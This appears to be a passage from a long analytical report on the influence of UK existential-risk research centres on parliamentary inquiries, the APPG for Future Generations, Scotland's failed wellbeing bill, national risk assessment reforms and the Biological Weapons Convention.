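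The committee's main recommendation was a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence to identify principles, advise the government and encourage public debate. This resembles what the four centers had asked for, and the committee cites their submission just before recommending it. But Nesta, a UK innovation foundation, had proposed a "Machine Intelligence Commission" in February 2016, before the inquiry opened. The campaign group Future Advocacy also suggested following Warnock, as did Nick Jennings, who represented a Royal Society working group at the same hearing as Cotton-Barratt. When an MP asked Cotton-Barratt whether AI needed its own ethics council, he replied that a planned council on data science was probably enough for the moment. The committee would quite likely have recommended a body like this even if no existential-risk center had taken part.

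The government responded on 16 January 2017, according to the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* (2016). Ministers never created the standing commission, but in November 2017 they announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation with a similar advisory role. If the new center counts as a late version of the recommendation, the government formally adopted the idea and then implemented it. The connection is loose, since the Conservatives' 2017 manifesto had promised a commission on data ethics and the Royal Society and British Academy had also called for a new body. The body that the existential-risk centers helped to suggest didn't work on existential risk, and its first large reviews dealt with online targeting and biased algorithms. In 2024 the government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, by then part of a ministry.

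### The Lords committee on AI

A House of Lords committee returned to the subject in 2017, took evidence from Bostrom, and published its report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, in April 2018. *Artificial Intelligence?*, a commentary by the UK think tank The Entrepreneurs Network, criticized the Lords for setting aside the possibility of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but acknowledged that Bostrom hadn't gone into the risks in his evidence. If so, the field's best-known advocate did not press his main concern with the committee, perhaps because its questions were about the economy and the near future.

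The last of the Lords' five proposed principles for an AI code was that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. That is close to what the centers wanted, but campaigners against autonomous weapons had made the same demand for years, so the principle is weak evidence of the centers' influence. The government's reply in June 2018 relied largely on bodies that ministers had already announced, including the data ethics center. On weapons, the committee had asked the UK to bring its unusually narrow definition of an autonomous system into line with other countries', but the Ministry of Defence said it had no plans to change it.

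## What did the UK parliamentary group for future generations achieve?

Witnesses such as Cotton-Barratt and Bostrom usually appeared before a committee once and had no further part in its work. In October 2017 a group of Cambridge students set up a more permanent body, the All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for Future Generations. The idea came from a research paper by Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan on how six countries, including Finland, Hungary and Wales, had tried to give people not yet born a voice in politics. Jones, O'Brien and Ryan argued that better policy for future generations would also reduce existential risk, and that an APPG would be a good first step towards cross-party support.

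The parliamentary group for future generations launched in Parliament on 22 January 2018 (CSER, 2018). Daniel Zeichner MP was the first chair, and 17 other MPs and peers joined, including Martin Rees. Students ran the secretariat, which CSER hosted.

### Money, members and staff

Students and volunteers kept the group going until March 2019. It then had 23 parliamentarians on its list and held an event about every three months, which few of them attended. Grants paid for two part-time staff from that month: Sam Hilton, a former civil servant, for four days a week, and Caroline Baylon, who came from defence and foresight work, for one. (Hilton is the weeatquince who reviewed the group's record in December 2025.)

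The APPG for Future Generations put the cost of its first 15 months with paid staff, to May 2020, at £38,000. Its two staff members could have earned more elsewhere, and the group estimated that the same work at their usual rates would have cost about £80,000. They ran 11 events, and the group's membership grew to 75.

*APPG for Future Generations Impact report* (Brian and Hilton, 2021) puts the group's costs for the next 13 months, to June 2021, at £63,500, which paid for 1.7 full-time staff. Natasha Brian was the new recruit. The group ran 13 more events and reached 108 members, or 7.5% of all MPs and peers, against a target of 10%. Membership carried no obligations. The secretariat considered seven MPs highly engaged, and the median event drew 13 parliamentarians.

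That was probably the group's peak. Hilton failed to raise money to expand, took another job in early 2021 and continued working for the group about one day a week. Brian resigned in March 2022. Baylon took over and shifted the group's focus towards defence, Ukraine and scenario planning. With support from the UN Development Programme, the APPG worked with a cross-party foresight group in the Ukrainian parliament on scenarios for rebuilding the country. Hilton's review lists the founding of that Ukrainian group in May 2022 among the APPG's achievements, but Hilton was not involved and did not look into it closely.

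In early 2024 Baylon had to leave for the United States because of a family emergency. There wasn't enough money to hire cover, and without a secretariat the APPG lost its registration in March. Baylon started to revive it in mid-2025, and by November it was registered again and holding events.

### The inquiry, the risk paper and Future Check

The group's largest research project was an inquiry into long-term thinking in UK policy-making, under a steering committee of five MPs and three peers. Witnesses included former heads of the civil service, former ministers, the head of the National Cyber Security Centre and the economist Angus Deaton. The group never published the result. In December 2025 Hilton said that a near-final draft existed but was dated and needed rewriting, which Baylon hoped to do within a few months.

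A smaller project, a paper on how the UK manages national risks, did much better. Hilton and Baylon, who were also research affiliates at CSER, launched it in February 2021. According to the APPG for Future Generations, they based it partly on interviews with 12 current and former civil servants, mostly in 2019, before Covid-19. They criticized the government for looking only about two years ahead and for relying on "reasonable worst-case scenarios", which describe a bad but plausible version of each risk and leave out the extremes. A Conservative and a Labour MP wrote forewords, and 23 parliamentarians and nine officials and parliamentary staff attended the online launch.

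In March 2021 the government promised, in its Integrated Review of security and foreign policy, "to review our approach to risk assessment". Brian and Hilton have better evidence than most advocates that their work contributed. Cabinet Office staff had emailed them in November 2020 to say that a review of the method was coming, and the Deputy National Security Adviser later wrote to thank Hilton for contributing to the Integrated Review. The email came three months before the launch, so the launch event can't have produced the promise, though officials may already have seen the text. The letter credits Hilton with contributing to a specific document, but it doesn't show which part his work affected. The government also had an obvious reason to review risk assessment, since it was a year into a pandemic.

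The APPG for Future Generations piloted Future Check, a scheme for testing bills, with the School of International Futures, a non-profit that promotes long-term planning. The group picked a bill, a volunteer assessed its long-term effects in more than 40 areas, and at least one other volunteer checked the work. Parliamentarians then received a list of problems, with questions to ask and amendments to propose. Brian and Hilton report that the first reactions were mostly positive, but do not mention any amendment passing. The scheme took only about 2.5% of staff time.

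### Lord Bird's bill

The staff spent much more of their time, about a quarter in both periods, on a campaign for a Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill. Lord Bird, the group's co-chair and the founder of *The Big Issue* magazine, led the campaign. The bill was modelled on a 2015 Welsh law that requires public bodies to consider the long term and created a commissioner to advise them.

Bird's private member's bill would have:

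- defined sustainable development in law and made the government set "wellbeing goals", with indicators to measure progress;
- required a "future generations impact assessment" for every proposed change in public spending, taxation or policy;
- created a UK commissioner for future generations and a joint committee of both Houses of Parliament;
- made certain companies report how their activities affect the wellbeing goals, and made public bodies consider the goals when they buy goods and services.

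Most of this has little to do with human extinction. The most relevant part was a national risk assessment covering the next 25 years, which the government would have had to publish after every general election. Wera Hobhouse, a Liberal Democrat MP and vice-chair of the group, praised that idea in the Commons in May 2021. The secretariat had drafted some of her speech.

In March 2020 the government first responded that it could not support the bill "as it stands". The campaigners took this as an invitation to redraft it, and the secretariat helped to make it more attractive to the Conservatives, who had won a large majority in December 2019. Bird introduced the new version in May 2021, after coming first in the Lords ballot for private members' bills, which gave it priority for debate. Only three peers spoke against it in the main debate. Simon Fell, a Conservative vice-chair of the group,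 introduced a version in the Commons that June. The Lords bill had reached committee stage by October, but it did not become law.

Ministers had not changed their minds about the bill. When the group wrote to the Attorney General about a German court ruling that climate policy had violated the rights of future generations, the Attorney General's office replied with its concerns about the bill, suggested that existing mechanisms were sufficient, and pointed to the government's climate policies. Many backbenchers were sympathetic to the campaign, but little of that goodwill led to further action. In January 2021, 66 MPs from eight parties joined online meetings with young supporters of the bill, but only 16 parliamentarians signed the letter asking the Prime Minister to introduce one.

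Brian and Hilton recommended spending less time on the bill in its existing form. The 2019 Labour and Green manifestos had promised a Future Generations Bill. The group thought it had probably contributed to those pledges, but neither party won the election.

### Scotland's promise

The Scottish commitment initially looked like the group's best result. Philippa Whitford, an MP from the Scottish National Party (SNP), which governs Scotland, became interested in Bird's bill after one of the group's events and wanted a Scottish version. The secretariat introduced her to Sophie Howe, the Welsh commissioner, and helped draft a resolution, which the SNP conference passed by a large majority in November 2020. The staff then brought Whitford together with Carnegie UK, Oxfam Scotland and other charities to build support for it.

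The SNP's April 2021 manifesto promised a "Wellbeing and Sustainable Development (Scotland) Bill", which would make public bodies consider the long-term consequences of their decisions for people's wellbeing, and the effects on sustainable development. Brian and Hilton regarded this as Whitford's resolution under a new title, but the charities were at least partly responsible for it. In January 2021, a joint letter to the First Minister (Foundation Scotland, 2021) had asked for a bill with exactly that title. The letter also asked for public bodies to take "full account" of the short- and long-term effects of their decisions on sustainable development, and the second half of the manifesto pledge repeats that request almost word for word. The letter's signatories may have borrowed the wording from Whitford's resolution, or both may have used an older text. The pledge, as Brian and Hilton quote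 it, mentions neither future generations nor a commissioner.

After the election, two Green politicians joined the Scottish government, and one of them, Patrick Harvie, took responsibility for appointing a commissioner. The government consulted on a bill in December 2023 and received 180 responses. The Greens left office in April 2024. Ministers eventually decided to reform the National Performance Framework, a set of official goals for Scotland that dates from 2007, instead of passing a law.

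Sarah Boyack, a Labour member of the Scottish Parliament, had meanwhile prepared a bill of her own with the same title, which she introduced in March 2025. It would have required public bodies to have "due regard" to wellbeing and sustainable development, and created a Future Generations Commissioner. The Scottish Parliament's *Stage 1 report on the Wellbeing and Sustainable Development (Scotland) Bill* (2025) explains why it failed. Ministers called the bill unnecessary and a burden on public bodies, and worried about the unknown cost of a commissioner. The Parliament had also decided in September 2025 that it already had enough commissioners of this kind. The Welsh example did little to help the bill's case, because the Auditor General for Wales had found that the law there was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". A majority of the committee supported the bill's aims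 but concluded that it should not proceed.

Members of the Scottish Parliament rejected the bill on 22 January 2026, according to Scottish Parliament TV's *Stage 1 Debate* (2026). The Parliament recorded 25 votes for and 91 against. In Pickering's *SNP vote down Boyack's Bill*, Boyack complains that the SNP had promised this bill and then voted it down weeks before an election.

The SNP stayed in power after the May 2026 election but did not revive the promise. The promised bill is not among the 50 headline pledges in the SNP's *On Scotland's Side* (2026) or the nine first-year bills in the Scottish Government's *Programme for Government 2026 to 2031* (2026). In the same program, the government plans to reduce the number of parliamentary commissioners, which makes a new one unlikely.

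Only the reformed framework remains. In September 2026 ministers confirmed seven new National Outcomes, and the one on sustainability refers to an environment "protected and restored" for future generations, according to the Scottish Government's *National Performance Framework*. This wording is official but imposes no legal duty. The old framework's record isn't encouraging. SPICe Spotlight's *What's Changing in Scotland's National Performance Framework and Why It Matters* (2026), from the Scottish Parliament's research service, reports that several major government documents, including the budget, made no meaningful reference to the old version.

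The government made a commitment, consulted on it and dropped it. If it had gone ahead, Scotland would have gained an office concerned mainly with sustainable development and climate targets. That might have helped with existential risk indirectly, as the Cambridge paper proposed, but the Welsh experience suggests that the effect would have been small.

### How the group scored itself

The secretariat quantified its own influence, which is unusual for a small advocacy group. It rated the importance of each change as low, medium or high, then estimated its own share of the credit and its counterfactual impact as percentages. Hilton scored the changes again four and a half years after they happened.

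| Change | Measure | 2021 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK review of risk assessment | Importance | High | Medium, with a question mark |
| | Attribution | 85% | 50% |
| | Counterfactual impact | 67% | 67% |
| Scottish commitment | Importance | Medium | Low |
| | Attribution | 95% | 45% |
| | Counterfactual impact | 95% | 95% |

The UK attribution score fell from 85% in 2021 to 50% because others, such as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), had done much to get the government to adopt the recommendations. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 85% covered only the risk review, while the 50% also covers the House of Lords committee on risk that the group had asked for. Hilton lowered the importance rating because the improvements were real but smaller than hoped, and hard to judge from outside government.

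For Scotland, Hilton lowered the attribution score because other organizations had kept up the pressure since 2021, and the importance score because less had changed than expected. Hilton set these scores before the January 2026 vote, when the bill already looked unlikely to pass. Anyone reviewing them again would have to consider whether a broken promise should receive any score.

In both cases, attribution fell mainly because Hilton's later scores also covered the years of work needed to get a promise carried out, while the 2021 scores covered only winning it. But the Scottish 95% was probably too high from the start. Brian and Hilton justified it by saying they knew of charities working on sustainable development but none that spoke for future generations. The SNP then adopted the charities' title and, at least, wording that the charities were also using.

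For the same reason, it's hard to see why Scotland's counterfactual score is still 95%. A coalition was already asking the First Minister for a bill with this name, so there was surely more than a 5% chance of a similar pledge without the group. Whitford's resolution may well have made the pledge more likely or stronger, which would justify a respectable score, but not one as high as 95%.

The reasoning behind the UK figure of 67% is more careful. Before writing the risk paper, Hilton would have put the chance of a review happening anyway at under 10%. The government then agreed so easily that Hilton raised the chance to about a third, because officials might already have been planning something similar. A third may still be too low, since Covid-19 might have prompted a review anyway.

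Brian and Hilton also claimed a major policy success for about every £35,000 spent. They divided roughly £101,500 in spending over the two periods by three successes: the Lords committee, the risk review and the Scottish pledge. Without the Scottish pledge, the figure rises to about £51,000, and it would be higher still at normal salaries. The other two successes were an inquiry and a promise of a review, which had not yet changed policy.

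Scores like these are useful because the scorers have to write down their reasons and evidence, such as the Cabinet Office email, so readers can dispute a particular step and show where the scorers were wrong. The group was often candid in other ways. In its first report, it admitted that it had not yet caused any concrete change in UK policy or law, and in its second, it called its role in the UN's 2021 plans for future generations negligible.

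But the percentages are only the secretariat's guesses. They would be much more convincing if someone independent had asked the SNP's manifesto writers and the Cabinet Office's risk team what they were planning before the group approached them. The secretariat's survey of its contacts is a poor substitute. Everyone who replied in 2021 agreed that the group had helped their work, but judging by the survey's percentages, only about 11 people replied, and people who found the group useless had little reason to reply.

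### Hilton's lessons

Hilton now thinks that more specific demands about particular risks could have achieved more than trying to make government better at long-term thinking in general. The group's record mostly supports this. The risk paper took about an eighth of staff time in its year and preceded a government commitment on the same subject, while the much broader bill took twice as much and came to nothing. In 2021 Hilton's main advice had been to make requests that officials would grant. But officials may have been about to make those changes anyway, so a group has to find requests that they are willing to grant but wouldn't have thought of, or got around to, by themselves.

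Follow-up by allies also seems to have helped in the UK. Hilton had feared that the group's gains would disappear once its staff moved on, and was relieved to find that allies had carried on the work. In Scotland, follow-up wasn't enough. In August 2025 the Wellbeing and Sustainable Development Working Group (2025), which included Carnegie UK and Oxfam Scotland, was still drafting model answers for supporters of Boyack's bill to send to the committee, but this persistence couldn't overcome ministers' objections to the cost.

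Hilton's last point is that small organizations are fragile. A family emergency closed the group for more than a year and a half, and a change of lead staff moved its work from pandemics and risk management to Ukraine, a topic its donors may not have expected to fund. Hilton has now left. The group has new officers and expects no further trouble, but in December 2025 its work still depended heavily on Baylon, who was looking for funding.

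## Did the House of Lords inquiry into extreme risks change how the UK prepares?

The House of Lords set up its Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee on 15 October 2020, as a second wave of Covid-19 was building in the UK. It was a special inquiry committee, which studies one subject for about a year and then closes. Peers propose subjects, and a panel of senior members picks a few. Martin Rees, co-founder of CSER, had pushed for this one, and the parliamentary group for future generations claims much of the credit. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, Hilton mentions working for Rees on the campaign while writing the group's paper on risk management with Caroline Baylon.

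Rees became one of the committee's 12 members. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and Lord Triesman, a former Foreign Office minister, both declared that they were visiting researchers at CSER, so with Rees, a quarter of the members had ties to the center. Between November 2020 and June 2021 the committee heard 85 witnesses, including former chief scientific advisers, generals, insurers and three novelists, but only four from FHI or CSER. It also received 99 written submissions.

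Unlike the witnesses, committee members read a confidential version of the National Security Risk Assessment and held two private conversations with ministers about possible changes to it, according to the committee's final report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (House of Lords, 2021). These conversations may have mattered as much as anything the committee published, but outsiders can't tell what came of them.

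### What the centers' researchers told the committee

Hilton gave the committee a detailed critique of the risk assessment. Officials scored the impact of each risk from 1 to 5. For deaths, a 4 meant 201 to 1,000 and a 5 meant anything above 1,000, so a disaster with 1,001 deaths, Covid-19 and an event that killed everyone in the UK would all score 5. Each step up the scale represented roughly five times as many deaths, so Hilton calculated that Covid-19 would have scored 7 or 8 on a scale that continued past 5. By the same arithmetic, an event that killed everyone in the UK would have scored 11.

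Officials also left out any scenario they expected to occur less than once in 100,000 years, and any emerging risk more than two years away. Until 2019 they had looked five years ahead. Hilton objected to the likelihood cut-off mainly because nobody can accurately estimate how likely some risks are, so the government ends up using a guess to decide whether to plan for them at all.

Ord told the committee in *Three lines of defence* that the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years was about one in six, including 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. Spread evenly over the century, one in six is about 0.18% a year, or once in 550 years, which is far above the cut-off. Ord's figure for natural pandemics, 1 in 10,000 per century, is equivalent to once in a million years and falls below it. So if officials had accepted Ord's figures, the cut-off wouldn't have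 excluded the risks that most worry existential-risk researchers. The short time horizon might have excluded them, as might doubts about the figures, which Ord calls rough personal estimates.

These two submissions were not independent. To show what was wrong with the existing system, Ord attached excerpts from Hilton and Baylon's paper.

The centers' other witnesses mostly discussed biology and foresight:

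- Piers Millett of FHI warned that people get caught up in likelihood and forget that some very rare events would do too much harm to ignore. Millett also thought that staff turnover and smaller budgets had weakened the UK's role in international forums.
- Cassidy Nelson, also of FHI, said that the technology for engineering biological weapons was advancing rapidly, and that nobody had oversight of research that could serve both good and harmful ends.
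- Simon Beard of CSER wanted futures work (the organized study of what might happen) to be transparent, open to challenge and done by a diverse group, but warned against the hype around it.
- Catherine Rhodes, CSER's executive director, spoke at the same biosecurity session as Nelson.

The committee cited Millett, Nelson and Beard in its report. It also quoted the CSER submission in which Avin and colleagues argued that international agreements are needed because many extreme risks are global. Most of these citations support background material or points that other witnesses had also made.

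Biosecurity is the main exception. Millett had said that carrying out the government's 2018 Biological Security Strategy would go a long way towards closing the gaps. The committee quoted this immediately before telling ministers to renew and implement the strategy. Even here, Millett was probably not essential, since a joint committee of both Houses had already complained of "a striking absence of strategic leadership" on biosecurity.

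The committee's most ambitious proposal was an independent office under a Government Chief Risk Officer. For this it cited other people, including Oliver Letwin, a former Cabinet Office minister, the statistician David Spiegelhalter, and Tim Stone of the Nuclear Industry Association. In its news item on the report, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) noted that a Chief Risk Officer and a longer time horizon had "featured in recent reports" by CSER, FHI and other researchers. That is accurate, and CSER stopped short of saying that the committee got the ideas from them. But Hilton had asked for an independent Chief Risk Officer by that exact title, and Rees could have raised the idea in private, which the report's footnotes would not show. The title is common in banks and insurance companies, so the match in wording is only modest evidence of influence.

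### "Future Proof" and the committee's plan

Ord's submission contained a costed plan for reorganizing the government. It followed the "three lines of defence" model from industry, in which the people who run an activity manage its risks, a second team oversees them, and independent auditors check both.

The first line would be eight units inside departments, each with two to six civil servants, working on subjects such as AI, biological security and the electricity grid. A new Deputy National Security Adviser for extreme risks, with an office of 11 people including the adviser, would hold the departments to account. Outside government, a National Extreme Risks Institute with 13 staff would audit the system and give advice. Ord put the cost at £8.26 million a year, less than 0.001% of UK public spending.

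Ord added that philanthropists might contribute about £5 million, and that about 20 experts had expressed interest in leading or working in the new bodies. This help would have made the plan cheaper and quicker to start. It would also have meant that people in the field helped fund and staff the public bodies they were asking for, which a cautious minister might well have disliked.

In June 2021, as the committee was finishing its hearings, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published a fuller set of proposals. *Future Proof*, by Toby Ord, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther (2021), covered biosecurity, AI, risk management and research funding. Mercer ran the think tank and was also a CSER affiliate.

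The committee's plan overlaps most with these proposals on risk management. Its Office for Preparedness and Resilience would set standards, audit departments and publish independent analysis, with a standing council of experts to challenge it. The office would combine the oversight and audit roles that Ord's submission had divided between the adviser's office and the institute. The committee also agreed with the centers on biosecurity, outside challenge and the Treasury's bias against preventive spending.

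The committee and the centers differed most on AI. Ord wanted a dedicated AI unit and a commitment to keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons. The committee held a hearing on AI, but its recommendations on central government, risk assessment and planning contain nothing specific to AI. It also asked for many things that the centers had not emphasized, such as better support for local emergency planners, a larger role for volunteers, and a public preparedness brochure modelled on Sweden's.

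At least one minister knew of the centers' work by then. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy* quotes Penny Mordaunt, the Paymaster General, as saying that the government needed to follow organizations like the Oxford institute and make "a fundamental step change". Mordaunt, who was responsible for resilience, also gave evidence to the committee, but she moved to another job in September 2021, before it reported.

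### What the committee meant by extreme risk

The committee used the broad UK meaning of extreme risk, and added that such events would hinder the government's strategic aims and could be only regional. Its case studies include two events that did not come close to threatening human survival: the 2010 eruption of Eyjafjallajökull, an Icelandic volcano, which closed 300 European airports and cost airlines $1.7 billion, and the 2019 damage to the Toddbrook Reservoir dam in northern England.

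CSER's own researchers disagreed about what the term covers. Hilton, writing as a CSER affiliate, included anything that could kill thousands of people, which is much closer to the committee's usage than to the narrow definition in the submission by Avin and colleagues.

A broad definition of extreme risk probably helped to get the report written, because peers who would not have spent a year on human extinction were willing to spend one on floods, power cuts and pandemics. The drawback is that an office auditing preparations for every emergency would spend most of its time on common ones.

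### From recommendation to practice

The House of Lords' *Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee* published its report on 3 December 2021 and ceased to exist the same day, according to its page. Its members had no formal duty to follow up with ministers afterwards. The government replied in 2022 and set out its main reforms that December in the Resilience Framework, a plan running to 2030.

| Reform | What the centers proposed | Lords report, 2021 | Government, 2022–23 | Position in 2025–26 |
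|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief Risk Officer with an independent office | Hilton: an independent officer with a unit. Ord: a senior adviser and an outside institute | An independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a Chief Risk Officer | A Head of Resilience inside the Cabinet Office | No independent office. A new Lords committee asks again for a senior officer |
| Longer time horizon | Hilton: look beyond two years | Five years, plus 15-year assessments of chronic, unlikely and major risks | Five years for accidents and natural hazards, two for malicious threats | A separate analysis of chronic risks |
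| Outside challenge | Hilton: more outside experts, more publication, perhaps a second opinion from an academic institute | An expert council and a presumption of publication | An outside review of the method, more expert input and a fuller public register | Updated public register, but no independent auditor |
| Low-probability risks | Hilton: include them and stop capping the impact scale | A short list of very high-consequence risks, and scores for vulnerability | A broader and much deadlier pandemic scenario, but still a five-point scale | Little further visible change |
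| Resilience spending | Ord: £8.26 million a year and a new discount rate | A flexible spending target | A promise of better-coordinated investment, without a target | Large sums for particular projects, but no general target |

In the Lords debate on the report in January 2023, the minister said the government had accepted nearly all the recommendations "in whole or in part" (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, 2023). That share is much higher than the roughly 40% of recommendations that governments accepted from Commons committees, but it can include recommendations accepted without their most important element, as happened with the independent office.

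Ministers did more about the committee's smaller requests. The committee asked them to bring back a National Security Council subcommittee on hazards, which had stopped meeting in 2019, and they created a new one for resilience. It also asked them to rename the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office team that compiled the risk assessment. They split the team in two, with one part for long-term resilience and one for crises.

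The clearest failure is the proposal for an independent office. The Head of Resilience is a civil servant who can guide departments but can't publicly audit them against ministers' wishes, and independence was the main point of the original proposal. Letwin had told the committee that no minister or ministry would ever persuade a Chancellor to spend money on "something that is not happening", so he wanted a body with its own legal powers.

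In July 2024 the public inquiry into Covid-19 also recommended an independent statutory body for preparedness. The pandemic should have made this reform easier, and the inquiry had far more publicity than any existential-risk center, but ministers did not create the body in their Resilience Action Plan of July 2025. A lack of good advice therefore can't be the only reason they resisted; an independent auditor would regularly embarrass whichever government was in office.

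Officials did lengthen the time horizon, and the change became part of their published method. Covid-19 explains this reform less well than the others. A pandemic had ranked among the government's top security risks for a decade, so officials would not have needed a longer horizon to spot one. Hilton and Baylon, however, had made a specific argument for the change, based on emerging technologies and other risks that grow over time.

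The centers were not alone in arguing for a longer outlook. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee that a two-year outlook gives "the wrong answer". For accidents and natural hazards, the change only restored the five-year horizon that officials had dropped in 2019. The centers may have helped to reverse a recent mistake, which is a useful but modest effect.

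Looking five years ahead instead of two also has little effect on the score of a steady risk. If a disaster has the same chance of happening every year, it is about 2.5 times as likely to happen within five years as within two. On the likelihood scale that officials used in 2021, each extra point meant a tenfold increase, so the longer period added the same amount, less than half a point, to every steady risk. The ranking changes only for risks that are growing, and a danger that might arrive in 15 years still falls outside the main assessment.

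The Chronic Risks Analysis of July 2025 partly fills this gap. It describes 26 long-term problems, such as climate change and antimicrobial resistance, that gradually weaken the country. The Resilience Framework had promised a process for such risks, and the Lords had asked for 15-year assessments of them, so the Lords' recommendation plausibly influenced the analysis. But a sudden catastrophe from a future technology doesn't fit the chronic category well. For example, the 2023 National Risk Register listed AI as a chronic risk and gave disinformation and lost economic competitiveness as examples of the harm it could do.

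The government already wanted outside challenge to its risk assessment when the inquiry began. Roger Hargreaves, the official in charge of the assessment, told the committee at its first hearing that finding independent challenge was "probably our highest priority for the next round". No researcher from FHI or CSER had yet given oral evidence. In the Integrated Review of March 2021, nine months before the committee reported, the government promised to review the assessment's methodology, and the Royal Academy of Engineering examined the method for the Cabinet Office that year.

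The Lords report can't have started this reform, but the parliamentary group's earlier paper, the hearings and the private conversations with ministers might have helped. The report may also have helped keep officials interested afterwards. In the 2023 debate, the minister said that extensive external challenge had made the new assessment more robust. In August 2023, the government published a longer and more detailed National Risk Register, with 89 risks. The committee had wanted officials to publish the whole lower-classified assessment except where this would harm national security, but the register is still only a selection from it.

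**Low-probability risks.** Pandemic planning has improved. In 2017 the register suggested that an emerging infectious disease might cause up to 100 deaths, while the government prepared mainly for influenza. The 2023 version has a general pandemic scenario with up to 840,000 deaths. Hilton and the committee had both criticized the old figure, but the pandemic is enough to explain the change, since no official could have kept that figure after Covid-19 had killed well over 100,000 people in the UK.

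The new scenario would kill a little over 1% of the population, which is still far from existential. Officials also kept the five-point impact scale, so the top score still covers everything from a very bad accident to the end of the country. The centers had criticized this scale, and their criticism depended less on Covid-19 than the rest of their case did, but the government did not act on it in the published register.

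The committee blamed the Treasury's *Green Book*, the official guide to judging whether public projects are worth their cost, for discouraging preventive spending. The standard discount rate was 3.5% a year for the first 30 years and 3% for the next 45. At those rates, preventing £1 billion of damage in 50 years' time is worth about £200 million today. One percentage point of the 3.5% represents the chance that some catastrophe or other upheaval wipes out the benefit first, so the possibility of an earlier disaster reduces the official value of preventing a later one.

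Ord had asked for a new discount rate, and several of the committee's other witnesses also objected to the existing one. The committee instead recommended a flexible spending target, based on the capabilities that the new office it had proposed thought necessary. Without the office there was nobody to set such a target, and ministers did not adopt one. They did spend on particular threats, and in 2025 the government announced more than £1 billion for a network of national biosecurity centers, following a new Biological Security Strategy in June 2023.

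The 2023 strategy did much of what the committee had asked for on biosecurity. It gave one minister clear responsibility, promised regular reports to Parliament and planned better surveillance for new diseases. It also covered deliberate attacks and laboratory accidents as well as natural outbreaks, which the centers had long wanted. But the pandemic had made such a strategy politically easy, and the joint committee had criticized the old one before the Lords inquiry heard most of its evidence. FHI's witnesses probably affected how much attention the government gave to engineered diseases, rather than whether it wrote a new strategy. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 also gave ministers new reasons, unrelated to the centers, to spend on resilience.

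### The second Lords inquiry

Several of these reforms, including the longer horizon and the fuller register, outlasted the Conservative ministers who began them. The Labour government elected in July 2024 updated the National Risk Register in January 2025 and published both the Chronic Risks Analysis and its own Resilience Action Plan in July 2025. Legislators also recommended an independent office, but it was never created.

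On 16 November 2026 another Lords committee, the National Resilience Committee, found the UK underprepared and called for a senior officer for resilience, much as the 2021 committee had. The repeated call is good evidence that the earlier reforms didn't settle who makes departments prepare. It is weak evidence that the centers still had influence, because by 2026 the idea had also come from the 2021 committee and, in a stronger form, from the Covid-19 inquiry. Unless the new officer can audit departments and publish the results without a minister's permission, the post would still, as Letwin objected, depend on the goodwill of the people it is supposed to push.

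## What have existential-risk researchers contributed to arms-control talks?

In arms control, the centers have to deal with all of a treaty's member states, rather than the one government they had to persuade in London, and a single member can often block a change. FHI and CSER researchers worked mainly on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), while FLI campaigned publicly on autonomous weapons and nuclear war.

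### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. Its members, 181 by mid-2018, may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban depends on purpose, so a laboratory can lawfully grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. It also covers any germ designed in the future, so members have never needed to update a list of banned agents.

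A ban on purposes is hard to check. A chemical arsenal usually consists of tonnes of agent that inspectors can find and measure, but a weapons maker can grow a biological one from a small sample, using much the same equipment as a vaccine plant. Because of this overlap, states can't verify biological research in the way they verify nuclear or chemical activities, according to Chatham House's *Can the Biological Weapons Convention address new biothreats?* (2021). The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history.

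In 1995 members began negotiating a system of declarations and inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. US officials argued that inspectors would miss cheats while exposing commercial and defense secrets. Members are instead supposed to report every year on matters such as their high-security laboratories and defensive research. Only 76 did so in 2017, according to *The 2018 Meetings of Experts* (2018), the BioWeapons Prevention Project's daily reports from Geneva.

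The Biological Weapons Convention's permanent staff, the Implementation Support Unit, started in 2006 with three posts, while the organization that enforces the ban on chemical weapons has about 500 employees. By 2018 unpaid dues threatened even this small unit, and five countries (Brazil, Venezuela, Nigeria, Libya and Argentina) owed more than three quarters of the money, according to the *Joint NGO Statement to Biological Weapons Convention Meeting of States Parties* (2018). In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord of FHI pointed out that the treaty's annual budget of $1.4 million was smaller than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. Campaigners have repeated the comparison ever since, and it is probably the centers' best-known contribution to debate about the treaty.

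### How outside experts take part

Only states can make decisions or submit official working papers at Biological Weapons Convention meetings. Non-governmental organizations (NGOs) attend as observers and traditionally speak in one short informal session. They had no such session in August 2018, because the new expert meetings lasted only a day or two each and had no general debate. Instead, the NGOs wrote their first joint position paper, and the chairs gave them a few minutes at the end of the day to present its main points.

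Governments can help experts speak at a meeting. The chair can invite a scientist as a "guest of the meeting", or a delegation can give an expert its speaking time, as the US did in 2018 for Gigi Gronvall of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Experts without such help can hold a lunchtime side event, though diplomats may not attend.

Much of experts' useful contact with diplomats happens between meetings. *Ninth Review Conference of the Biological Weapons Convention* (Klein, Hobson and Sundaram, 2023), a CSER report on a workshop with officials and academics, advises experts to work with diplomats over time rather than concentrate on "headline events", where delegations are busy and have largely settled their positions.

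### What FHI and CSER staff did

Piers Millett knew the convention best. Millett had worked for it for more than a decade before joining FHI, according to SB7's conference biography, *Piers Millett*. FHI gained an insider, but it can't take credit for Millett's earlier work at the UN.

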